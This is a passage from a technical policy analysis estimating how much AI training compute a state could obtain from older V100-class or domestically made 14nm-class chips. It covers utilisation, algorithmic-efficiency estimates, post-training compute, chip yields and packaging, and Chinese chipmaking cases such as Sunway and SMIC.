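The A100's peak throughput is 2.5 times the V100's, and nearly all of this gain comes from the newer manufacturing process. The two dies are almost the same size (826 and 815 mm²), but the A100 has 54 billion transistors and the V100 has 21 billion. Both chips peak at a little under 6 trillion FLOP/s per billion transistors, so the A100's design, unlike the V100's, did not get more arithmetic out of each transistor than its predecessor's.

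The remaining factor of about 1.2 in the threefold gain comes from higher utilisation, and some of that improvement should be possible on older chips. Narayanan and colleagues reached 52% of peak with a trillion-parameter model, compared with 36% for DeepSpeed on V100s. They attribute the difference to a pipelining schedule that leaves chips idle for less time, fused operations, faster chips and links, and a larger cluster.

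*Fusing* combines several small operations into one program, so that the chip loads the data from memory once instead of several times. In the A100 tests, it made a GPT-3-sized model 19% faster and a 530-billion-parameter model 11% faster. The new pipelining schedule added up to 10%. V100 owners could adopt both software changes, but the tests did not measure how much they would help on that chip. They might help more than on the A100, since the V100 is also short of memory bandwidth. The A100's 80 GB of memory and faster links are harder to copy, though they depend less on the manufacturing process than its arithmetic speed does.

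A builder who stays at 12nm should therefore expect to lose most of the factor of 2.5, but could recover some of the rest with better software.

### How far to trust the tests

Most of these tests were run by Nvidia's staff, who know the chips especially well. Shoeybi, Puri and their colleagues all worked there, as did half of the team behind the climate run. In *Exascale Deep Learning for Climate Analytics*, a talk at Nvidia's own conference, Kurth and Romero (2019) say the team "tweaked" the climate network to run well on the V100's tensor cores. A state would want to train whatever model is most useful to it, and that model may suit the chip less well.

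Frey and colleagues provide an independent check, deliberately using the ordinary settings a typical researcher would. BERT ran up to 76 times faster as they went from 2 to 424 V100s. If they measured this speedup from the two-chip run, it is only 36% of perfect scaling, compared with 85% for Puri and colleagues' tuned network on 128 chips. Frey's BERT has only 110 million parameters, and spreading a small model over hundreds of chips is inefficient because each chip has little to compute between exchanges of data. The result is a warning about careless scaling, but it would be too pessimistic as an estimate for a competent team training a large model. Some of Frey and colleagues' other results are also hard to interpret, because they report two quite different scaling rates for the same image model.

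The tests were also much shorter than a run of GPT-3's size, which would take months on a thousand V100s. Puri and colleagues' main run lasted about four hours, and Megatron-LM's longest took days. Over months, chips fail and training has to restart from the last saved state. None of the published rates includes this lost time, so an estimate should subtract it separately.

The climate run is weak evidence of how much communication between chips slows language-model training, because each V100 held the whole network and the chips only had to average their gradients. A model of GPT-3's size has to be spread over many servers, and Shoeybi and colleagues expected that even a 16-billion-parameter model would not fit on one of their 16-chip servers. No published V100 run of a language model used more chips than RedPajama-INCITE, so the throughput lost to communication on a much larger cluster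 is not publicly known.

### A range for estimates

| Test | V100s | Model | Reported rate per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | Rate at 6 FLOP per parameter per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoeybi and colleagues | 1 | 1.2 billion parameters | 39 | unknown |
| Shoeybi and colleagues | 512 | 8.3 billion parameters | 29.5 | 19 |
| Puri and colleagues | 128 | recurrent, 90 million parameters | none | 39 |
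| Kurth and colleagues | 27,360 | image model | 36.5 | does not apply |
| DeepSpeed, cited by Narayanan and colleagues | roughly 800 | 1 trillion parameters | 45 | about 34, if the 45 includes repeated work |
| OpenAI's figure for GPT-3 | unknown | 175 billion parameters | 24.6 | 24.6, if it excludes repeated work |

For training a large language model, a reasonable range is 20 to 35 trillion FLOP/s per V100. That is 16 to 28% of peak, so the common assumption of 30% utilisation is slightly optimistic for this chip. A cautious central value is about 25 trillion FLOP/s. The low end of the range is close to what Megatron-LM achieved in actual training, and the high end is close to the DeepSpeed result and the 288-year estimate. At these rates, a thousand V100s would do 5 to 9 × 10^22 FLOP in 30 days.

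This range uses the usual count of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. With a count of 8, the range is 27 to 47 trillion, and the training time is the same.

For a new 14nm-class chip, the V100's percentages of peak are a better guide than its absolute rates, but only if the chip has as much memory bandwidth relative to its peak rate. Doubling the matrix units without increasing memory bandwidth would double the peak rate but raise the sustained rate much less. A chip with better links between chips could do somewhat better than a V100. Google's TPU v3, which has a purpose-built network, sustained 30% of its peak on Gopher by the same count, or about 37 trillion FLOP/s per chip.

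## What the same compute buys now

A thousand V100s running at 25 trillion FLOP/s each would take about five months to perform the arithmetic used to train GPT-3. A state that used those five months well would now get a much better model than GPT-3, because developers have learned to train better models with the same number of FLOP. Researchers call this improvement *algorithmic efficiency* and usually measure it by how much the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen. A recipe that matches an older model with a tenth of the FLOP is ten times as efficient.

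### Chinchilla

Gopher and Chinchilla, two DeepMind models trained with nearly equal compute, offer the clearest comparison. Hoffmann and colleagues gave Chinchilla 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, up from 300 billion for Gopher.

Laboratories had been making their models larger while keeping the training text at about 300 billion tokens. A 2020 scaling study by Kaplan and colleagues had encouraged this. It implied that a laboratory with ten times the budget should make its model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues checked that advice with their 400 smaller models. One of their experiments went as follows:

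1. They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP.
2. At each budget they trained models of several sizes, giving the smaller ones more tokens so that the total FLOP stayed the same.
3. They found the size with the lowest *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token.
4. They extended the trend to Gopher's budget, which was nearly 200 times larger than any they had tested.

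This method pointed to about 63 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens for Gopher's budget. Two other methods gave 67 billion and 40 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to the losses:

loss ≈ E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, the second term is the penalty for too small a model, and the third is the penalty for too little text. Gopher's designers made the second term small but left the third large. The fit suggests that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues reached a different answer partly because they used the same training schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than necessary.

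| | GPT-3 | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billion) | 175 | 280 | 70 |
| Training tokens (billion) | 300 | 300 | 1,400 |
| FLOP at 6 per parameter per token | 3.1 × 10^23 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 43.9% | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 60.5% | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 78.9% | 79.2% | 80.8% |
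| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage | 76.2% | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Natural Questions, facts from memory, 64 examples | 29.9% | 28.2% | 35.5% |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse on four. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench test collection, it averaged 65.1%, compared with Gopher's 54.4%. DeepMind also made a few other changes, including a different optimiser (the rule for updating the parameters) and a slightly different mix of text, so the split between parameters and tokens may not explain the whole gain. Training on more text also raises the chance that a test passage was in the training data, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on tests that only measure text prediction than on MMLU and BIG-bench.

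The comparison with GPT-3 is looser because Chinchilla used nearly twice as much compute. The table also shows that extra compute improved results little when it went into more parameters. Gopher used more compute than GPT-3 but scored lower on LAMBADA and Natural Questions.

Chinchilla's method works on 16nm chips. DeepMind trained the model partly on TPU v3 chips, which are 16nm, in bf16. Chinchilla is also smaller than Gopher, which eases the memory shortage that slowed Gopher's training so much. At Gopher's 9 bytes per parameter, training Chinchilla would have required about 0.6 terabytes of memory, a quarter of Gopher's total.

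### GPT-3's budget in 2025

By Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, the best use of GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP would be a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens. Developers now often go much further and train a small model on far more text. This gives up some performance for the training compute, but the finished model is cheaper to run. GPT-3's budget would cover:

6 × 7 billion parameters × 7.5 trillion tokens ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

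The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle has published a run close to this. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models released with their training data and code. The institute trained the smaller model, which has 7 billion parameters, on 5.93 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 billion tokens of long documents. The shortcut gives about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 81% of GPT-3's budget.

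The actual figure is probably a little higher. Ettinger and colleagues report 7,700 tokens a second per chip, at 43% of peak. If the chips were H100s, as they were for the larger Olmo 3 model, that is about 55 billion FLOP per token, compared with 42 billion by the shortcut. Most of the difference probably comes from attention, which the shortcut leaves out. Attention takes more compute per token as sequences get longer, and Olmo 3 trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, four times as long as GPT-3's. At 55 billion FLOP per token, the run would have taken about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3.

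The previous model in the series, OLMo 2 7B, took less compute. Its main training stage used about 4 trillion tokens, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), a neuroscience paper that used the model. That comes to 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, a little over half of GPT-3's total.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OLMo 2 7B (2024) | Olmo 3 7B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
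| FLOP at 6 per parameter per token | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.6 × 10^23 |
| MMLU | 43.9% | about 64% | about 67% |
| HellaSwag | 78.9% | 82.2% | 77.7% |
| LAMBADA | 76.2% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| Natural Questions | 29.9% | 37.4% | 32.6% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | no score | 67.1% | 75.5% |
| HumanEval, short programming problems | no score | 16.3% | 49.1% |

The overall MMLU figures for the two Olmo models are averages of the scores Ettinger and colleagues give for four groups of subjects. The GPT-3 column comes from Hoffmann and colleagues. The two teams worded and scored their tests differently, so gaps of a few points mean little. On Winogrande, a test of ambiguous pronouns, Olmo 3 7B scores 85.7% and Chinchilla 74.9%. Olmo 3 7B is a tenth of Chinchilla's size, so most of that large lead probably comes from the difference in scoring.

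With about the same compute as GPT-3, a model with 4% of its parameters scores more than 20 points higher on MMLU, a gap too wide for differences in wording to explain. Some of the gain may come from practice with the format, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included general-knowledge questions in the second stage of training. Discussion of the tests has also accumulated on the web for years, though the Olmo team built a tool to remove test material from its data.

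GPT-3 holds up well on the older tests, which measure language and recall. It beats both small models on LAMBADA, and all three models score close together on HellaSwag. OLMo 2 beats Olmo 3 on all three of the older tests despite using a third less compute, but Olmo 3 is well ahead in mathematics and scores three times as high in programming. The Olmo team chose Olmo 3's training data to improve those two skills. The same amount of compute can therefore produce quite different models, and a state would choose the data for the abilities it wanted.

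### Estimates of the yearly gain

Several groups have tried to put the improvement into a single annual rate.

The best-known estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of about 3 each year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with scores on standard collections of text from Wikipedia and newspapers. They fitted a version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula in which each parameter and each token counts for more as the years pass. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). The estimate covers only pre-training, the main stage, in which the model learns to predict text.

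A later paper by some of the same researchers gives about 6 times. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on one scale of capability using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the return on extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The average k was 0.168 across three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each of which came in four sizes built with the same recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which has the same effect as multiplying the compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

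The estimated rate is very sensitive to k because k appears in an exponent. The LLaMA 2 models gave k = 0.20 and a rate of 4× a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models gave k = 0.12 and a rate of 20× a year. Ho and Denain's team were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it, so their full range is 1× to 50× a year.

The highest estimates of algorithmic progress come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff also wrote Scher and Thiergart's report on verification. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) picks a level of capability, lists the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fits a line through those models over time. The data cover 2023 to 2025 and include post-training. The median across capability levels was a 16-fold fall per year in the compute needed, and an average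 weighted by the analyst's judgement was about 60-fold. For the following year, MIRI expected a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

| Estimate | Years covered | What the measure holds fixed | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012 to 2023 | score at predicting text | 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | mostly 2023 to 2025 | capability across 38 tests | 6 times (1 to 50) |
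| MIRI | 2023 to 2025 | capability on a published index | 16 to 60 times |

Other evidence falls in between. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two more estimates close to the lowest figure. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed a gain of about 4 times a year, and an estimate based on the falling price of using open models gives about 3 times. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the literature and gives a personal best guess of 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50, counting all stages of training. It also compares two models trained with about the same compute, much like the Olmo case. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025, scores far above GPT-3 on MMLU, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

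### Why the estimates disagree

The three main estimates measure different things. Models learn to predict Wikipedia text almost entirely in pre-training. Scores on mathematics or programming tests also depend on later training and on data chosen for the purpose, the areas where developers have worked hardest since 2023. An estimate based on such tests would be higher even if nothing else changed.

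The estimated rate also depends on which models are counted. Ho and Denain's team got 6 times a year when they followed the most capable models and 9 times when they followed those with the best methods for their compute. MIRI's approach is closer to the second. It measures *catch-up*, in which a developer reaches a level that another has already reached. That developer can copy published methods and may be able to train on a stronger model's output. Ho and Denain's team left out models trained on such output.

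A state with old chips would be catching up at first, so the higher rates could apply to it. They would stop applying once it matched the best public models. This matters for an agreement meant to prevent models more capable than any that exist.

None of these rates can safely be compounded over many years. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and a gain of 3 times a year compounds to 729 times over six years. At that rate, a state could now match GPT-3 with about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, barely more than Google used for BERT in 2018. At 16 times a year, one V100 could train a model to match GPT-3 in about 12 minutes. Nobody has proposed extending the faster rates that far, and Ho and colleagues warned against doing so with theirs. Their trend implied a gain of 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023, but no pair of models in their data showed a gain that large.

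Much of the past gain from better algorithms came from a few large changes, and GPT-3 already had the largest, the transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, the older design that OpenAI Five used. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale, and a better balance of parameters and training tokens accounts for most of the rest. Epoch AI estimates the total gain at over 20,000 times for a run of 10^23 FLOP. Without the transformer's share, a gain of about 16 times remains for all later changes, not counting most improvements in data.

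That factor of 16 is also uncertain. The experiments behind it used at most 10^18 FLOP, so applying it to a GPT-3-sized run means extrapolating by five orders of magnitude. In those experiments, the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from 6 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Ho and colleagues say the gain from Chinchilla's balance also grows with scale, and they estimate it at 2 to 4 times for the largest models of the day. A builder with a small cluster would therefore gain less from some of the published methods than the laboratories that developed them did.

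Ho and colleagues estimate in a 2025 paper that better methods and data alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, while the most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart, so a state with fixed compute would take three or four years to make that jump if it kept up with the rest of the field's methods. It would also fall steadily further behind laboratories that were adding chips.

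A direct comparison with a model like Olmo 3 is a more reliable way to judge an old cluster than any annual rate, because someone has actually trained the model.

### Which gains reach old chips

The shift from Gopher to Chinchilla, toward smaller models trained on more data, applies fully to old chips and makes them easier to use because smaller models need less memory. At 9 bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 63 GB for training, not counting intermediate results. One server with eight 16 GB V100s could probably hold it, while GPT-3 would have filled at least a dozen such servers. Together's RedPajama-INCITE project trained a model of this size on V100s, but with one trillion tokens, compared with six trillion for Olmo 3.

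A small model is harder to spread over a very large cluster. Ettinger and colleagues processed 4 million tokens between updates, or about 500 of their sequences. If each server of eight V100s took one sequence, the run could use up to about 4,000 chips. Using more would require either larger batches, from which the model may learn less per token, or splitting sequences across servers.

Better data transfers just as easily, since a training set is a collection of files. Epoch AI suspects that data account for most of the recent gains, as developers have moved from raw web pages to text they filter, rewrite or generate for particular skills. The Olmo team has publicly released 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text for pre-training and another 2 trillion of specialised material, so a state could skip years of work by downloading it. The best private data is harder to get. Epoch AI reports that Surge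 AI, which sells data to AI laboratories, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, and its customers don't publish what they buy.

*Distillation* trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, so it helps only if the builder has a model to copy. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the compute. The 3% excludes the compute Google used to train BERT. A covert builder could use an open model as the teacher instead of training its own. But distillation mostly helps a student approach its teacher's performance, so it saves less compute as the state nears the best model it can obtain. Synthetic data written by a stronger model has the same limit.

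Some newer methods save arithmetic by using more memory or faster links, so they suit the V100 badly. A mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 needs fewer FLOP per token, but the chips must still store all of its parameters. Each token must also reach the chips that hold the parameters it uses, which is slow over the links between V100 servers. Hoffmann and colleagues noted in 2022 that the benefit of mixture-of-experts seemed to diminish for very large models, though developers have since improved the method.

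Long sequences are difficult for the same reason, because a chip must store more intermediate results for each one. Olmo 3 handles up to 65,000 tokens at once, which matters for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Ettinger and colleagues reduced the load by limiting attention to the previous 4,096 tokens in three of every four layers. A builder with stockpiled V100s would probably have to accept shorter sequences, or divide each one among several chips and lose speed.

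Eight-bit arithmetic lets a chip perform more FLOP per second but leaves the FLOP needed for training about the same. An analyst who has already included it in a chip's speed would count the gain twice by also treating it as algorithmic efficiency. The same goes for the fused operations and faster attention code that the Olmo team used to reach 43% of peak. Olmo 3 trained entirely in bf16, which the V100's tensor cores don't support, so a team repeating the run on V100s would need to use fp16 with loss scaling.

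### Compute outside pre-training

Nearly all the published totals for old runs are for pre-training, which used to take almost all the compute for a language model. Developers now use much more compute than before for *post-training*, the stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. One of these stages is reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that produced AlphaZero. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model marks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

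Ettinger and colleagues published the timetable for their larger model, Olmo 3 32B, which they trained on up to 1,024 H100s. Pre-training took about 47 days, including two shorter stages that followed training on general text. Post-training took about 9 more days. The team ran several versions of most stages to find good settings, and lost at least a day to unstable machines. After the release, they continued the best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips.

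Pre-training took roughly 43,000 chip-days. If all 1,024 chips were busy throughout the 9 days, post-training took about 9,000, and the later run added 4,700. Post-training therefore used up to a third as much compute as pre-training. Token counts would make that share look much smaller. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for the post-training of the Olmo 3 family, which is less than 1% of the pre-training text. The count probably leaves out repeated attempts and much of the text the models generated for themselves.

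The extra compute helped a lot in some areas. The final reasoning version of Olmo 3 32B scored 80.6% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, while OLMo 2 32B, the previous model of the same size, scored 4.6%. OLMo 2's training also included reinforcement learning, but on fewer kinds of task. The new model had newer pre-training data and learned from examples of long step-by-step reasoning, so the gain did not come from reinforcement learning alone. On PopQA, a test of obscure facts, the new model scored lower, at 30.9% compared with 37.2%.

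Post-training also suits old chips better than their peak speed suggests. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating text one token at a time, which usually depends more on a chip's memory bandwidth than on its arithmetic speed. A V100 has an eighth of an H100's 16-bit peak but roughly a quarter of its memory bandwidth, so its disadvantage might be smaller here than in pre-training, as long as the model fits in memory. The chips generating text can also work independently, as 5,000 first-generation TPUs did when generating self-play games for AlphaZero.

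This is a problem for an agreement that limits training runs by their pre-training FLOP. Scher and Thiergart use such limits as their example, but note that governments may later need to cover post-training and inference. They list algorithmic progress among the main difficulties for verification, since a fixed threshold allows more capable models every year. One of their most promising tools is a cap on data flowing in and out of a small group of chips, high enough for running a finished model but too low for joining a large training run. Generating text for reinforcement learning means running a model, so much of it could continue under the cap. The chips would still need regular copies of the updated model, about 14 GB each for 7 billion parameters in 16-bit numbers, and a strict enough cap would slow those transfers down.

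## Whether a builder could make such chips

TSMC made the processors behind the published runs, and Korean companies made the memory. A state outside that supply chain would have to make both itself, and the runs are no evidence that it could.

Most of the evidence on whether a builder could make such chips comes from China, whose government has spent tens of billions of dollars on making chips at home. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) describes the task as copying in one country a supply chain that runs through Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. Most other states would start much further behind.

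### Wafers for 10,000 processors

The processors are the easiest part to count. A standard wafer is 300 mm across and has about 87 times the area of a V100 die. Fewer than 87 dies fit, because dies are rectangles and the ones at the round edge are incomplete. A common approximation subtracts those, with d for the wafer's diameter and A for the die's area:

dies per wafer ≈ (π × d² ÷ 4A) − (π × d ÷ √(2A)) ≈ 86.7 − 23.3 ≈ 63

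Some of the 63 will not work. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and a contaminant or a badly etched wire at any of them can ruin a die. If defects fall at random, the Poisson formula gives the share of dies that have none:

yield = e^(−A × D)

A V100 die covers 8.15 cm². At 0.1 defects per cm², 44% of dies have no defects, so a wafer gives 28 good dies and 10,000 good dies take about 360 wafers. At 0.2 defects per cm², only 20% of dies have no defects, and 10,000 good dies take about 810 wafers.

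Designers can make many faulty dies usable by including spare parts. Nvidia's V100 white paper describes a die with 84 identical blocks of cores, of which the product uses 80. After testing, the manufacturer can switch off up to four faulty blocks and still sell the die as a V100. A defect in a part that has no spare, such as a memory controller, usually still makes the die unusable.

Suppose that the 84 blocks cover 60% of the die and that each defect there spoils a different block. The die then works if the other 40% is perfect and the blocks have at most four defects:

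yield ≈ e^(−0.4 × A × D) × (chance of at most four defects in the blocks)

At 0.2 defects per cm², this gives 52% instead of 20%.

| Defects per cm² | Dies with no defect | Wafers for 10,000 perfect dies | Wafers if four blocks may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 360 | 220 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 810 | 310 |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 9,300 | 900 |

The 60% is an assumption, but spare blocks clearly help a manufacturer most when its process produces many defects. Chiplet designs join several small dies in one package, and wafer-scale designs route around the faults on an uncut wafer. Both also lose less silicon to each defect.

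None of these totals is large for a commercial factory. A plant that starts 10,000 wafers a month would start 810 in under three days. A builder with plenty of wafers could therefore tolerate a low yield, as long as the defects are random. The formula does not cover a fault that affects every die, such as two layers that never line up. A process with that kind of fault would produce no working dies, however many wafers the builder used.

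Experience seems to matter a lot for yields. Samsung and TSMC both began mass-producing 3nm chips in 2022, and Grunewald and Phenicie cite reported early yields of 10 to 20% for Samsung and 60 to 80% for TSMC. A factory new to the 14nm class might do worse than any row of the table for its first year or two.

### What the wafer count leaves out

Each V100 has four stacks of HBM, so 10,000 chips need 40,000 stacks. In the 16 GB version, each stack contains four memory dies, for a total of 160,000. A logic factory can't simply switch to making memory dies, because memory cells need a different process. The memory maker also has to thin the dies, run vertical wires through them and bond them into a stack, which one bad layer can spoil.

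The processor and its memory then sit on an *interposer*, a piece of silicon that carries the wires between them. The V100's interposer has to be larger than the processor and its four memory stacks combined. At about 92 mm² per stack, that is at least 1,180 mm², well over the reticle limit of about 850 mm². The manufacturer therefore has to join the patterns from separate exposures without breaking any wires.

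Mounting the parts wastes some of them. If each of the five parts goes on correctly 95% of the time, 77% of the packages work (0.95 to the fifth power). Ten thousand finished chips would then take about 12,900 good processors and 52,000 good memory stacks. Epoch AI makes a similar point about Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, noting that larger packages have more chances to fail and that each failure destroys more valuable parts.

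Chinese companies were already strong in ordinary packaging in 2023, when they held 14% of the world market for assembly, testing and packaging, according to Grunewald and Phenicie. But Taiwanese companies dominated the advanced packaging that HBM requires.

The builder would also need a chip design. Engineers fit each design to a factory's *process design kit*, which describes what its process can make. The V100's layout suits TSMC's 12nm process, so a builder who obtained the files would still have to redo much of the work for another factory. Grunewald and Phenicie estimate that designing a leading AI chip takes a year or more. Google deployed its second TPU 27 months after its first and its third 15 months after that, although the projects may have overlapped. Mistakes that appear only in finished silicon are slow to correct, since a new logic wafer would probably take months. Epoch AI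 allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the Ascend chip that uses it.

Even if each chip works, a builder needs software to train a model across many of them. Huawei first released CANN, the software for its Ascend AI chips, in 2018. According to Epoch AI, when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei had more money, staff and customers than a secret programme would have. A secret programme might need to train only one kind of model, so its software could be simpler, but it would have far fewer users to find faults.

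### Sunway and BaGuaLu

China's New Generation Sunway supercomputer, in Wuxi, is the most informative case of AI computing on 14nm-class chips made outside TSMC's supply chain. The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* describes its processor, the SW26010-Pro, as a 14nm chip that SMIC made for a state research centre, but gives no source for SMIC's role. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021), a paper about a simulation on the machine, describes the processor as "homegrown".

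The SW26010-Pro has six groups of 65 cores, and one core in each group manages the other 64. Its 16-bit peak is 55.3 trillion FLOP/s, a little under half of a V100's. The designers built it for scientific simulation as well as AI, so it has a high 64-bit peak of about 14 trillion FLOP/s.

The designers also avoided HBM. Each processor uses 96 GB of DDR4, the ordinary server memory of the time, which delivers 307 GB/s, a third of the V100's memory bandwidth. The gap is smaller relative to arithmetic speed, because the designers also gave the chip less arithmetic capacity. At peak, it can move about 5.6 bytes for every thousand 16-bit operations, while the V100 can move about 7.

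The simulation in the 2021 paper ran on 107,520 of these processors, so the manufacturer had delivered at least that many working chips by then. Their combined 16-bit peak is about 5.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s, the same as 48,000 V100s or 6,000 H100s. This is good evidence that a plant outside the usual supply chain can make more than 100,000 14nm-class processors. The cost is largely unknown because nobody has published how many wafers the job took. The Next Platform could only guess at the yield and suspected that the chips ran very hot.

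*BaGuaLu*, which researchers presented in 2022, describes an attempt to train very large AI models on this machine. The team came from Tsinghua University, Alibaba and other Chinese institutions. They used 96,000 processors to run a model with 14.5 trillion parameters in mixed precision at more than 10^18 FLOP/s:

10^18 FLOP/s ÷ 96,000 ≈ 10.4 trillion FLOP/s per processor

That is 19% of the 16-bit peak, close to the 20% that OpenAI's figure for GPT-3 implies for the V100. Each Sunway processor was about 40% as fast as a V100 running at 25 trillion FLOP/s.

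At that speed the machine would finish the arithmetic for training GPT-3 in under four days. But BaGuaLu was a test of speed and scale. The abstract says that the system "has the capability to train" models with 174 trillion parameters, and the researchers did not claim to have trained a finished model of that size. The South China Morning Post, however, reported that the team had used the machine to train such a model.

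Training a dense model with 174 trillion parameters on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take about 3 × 10^26 FLOP by the training formula, or ten years at BaGuaLu's speed. BaGuaLu's models were mixtures of experts, which need much less compute, so their parameter counts are a poor guide to how much training the machine could do. The useful result is the sustained rate, but it was measured in a test, not over months of operation.

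The machine was still running in 2025. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) reports that it has 102,400 processors, and that its network has only 48 links going on to the rest of the machine for every 256 coming up from the processors. If every processor sends data to distant ones at once, each gets less than a fifth of its full network speed. That may not matter much for some simulations, but training a large language model involves sending a lot of data between chips.

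*BaGuaLu-2* (2026) presents a later training system with the same name. In tests, the system sustained 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 12,288 GPUs, twice the first system's speed with about an eighth as many processors.

### Baidu's Kunlun

Baidu, the Chinese search company, designed its first Kunlun chip, but Samsung made it in Korea on a 14nm process and used its own packaging to join it to HBM. In December 2019 the two companies announced that the chip was ready for production. They said it had 512 GB/s of memory bandwidth and could perform up to 260 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second at 150 watts.

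The companies' main example was inference with ERNIE, Baidu's language model, which they said ran three times as fast on Kunlun as on conventional accelerators. They did not report training a model to completion. Baidu moved to a 7nm process for the next Kunlun.

Kunlun is evidence that a company new to AI chips could design a competitive one for the 14nm class. It is not evidence about manufacturing, because Baidu bought the hard parts from Samsung, as Nvidia did from TSMC. Sunway's silicon was probably made in China, so it is better evidence about manufacturing, but the chip didn't need HBM or an interposer.

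### Who makes 14nm-class logic in China

SMIC is the Chinese company with the best-documented 14nm-class production. TechInsights' *Loongson 3A6000 CPU Advanced CMOS Process Analysis* uses electron microscopy of a Chinese desktop processor to conclude that SMIC probably made it on a 12nm FinFET process. The evidence on Huawei's Kunpeng 930 server processor is weaker. TrendForce (2025) relays a teardown by an X user, according to which SMIC made the input/output die, possibly at 14nm, and TSMC made the computing dies at 5nm. TSMC also runs a 16nm plant in Nanjing, but a Chinese programme could not count on a Taiwanese company to make its chips.

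SMIC can almost certainly make 14nm-class chips. It brought a 7nm-class process into volume production in 2023 and has since moved to a denser one, and both are harder than 14nm. It is harder to say whether SMIC could make 14nm-class chips without foreign machines.

SMIC uses immersion lithography, a form of deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, for such processes, and ASML makes most of the machines. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) reports that 70% of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024 went to Chinese buyers. That year, SMIC and other Chinese firms bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest American and allied suppliers, 66% more than in 2022. The export controls apply to all of China only for the most advanced immersion machines. For the others, they apply to particular companies, so most Chinese firms can still buy them.

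The machines also need regular servicing by their manufacturer, ASML. CNAS, a Washington think tank, cites an expert who says this has to happen about every six months, and CNAS argues that China's machines would degrade significantly within a year without it. CNAS wants tighter controls, so it has reason to stress China's dependence on ASML, but ASML does still service machines there.

CNAS reports that SMIC is testing a Chinese replacement, an immersion machine from the start-up Yuliangsheng, and expects it to take years to become commercially useful. A 14nm-class chip needs fewer repeated exposures than a 7nm one, so a domestic machine might be good enough for the older process first. For now, a Chinese builder would have to use foreign machines it already owns, which it could keep running for a while with spare parts and machines taken from other lines. A state without China's stock of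 equipment would have to buy from ASML or one of the few other companies that make these machines.

### Huawei's Ascend chips and the Horinger site

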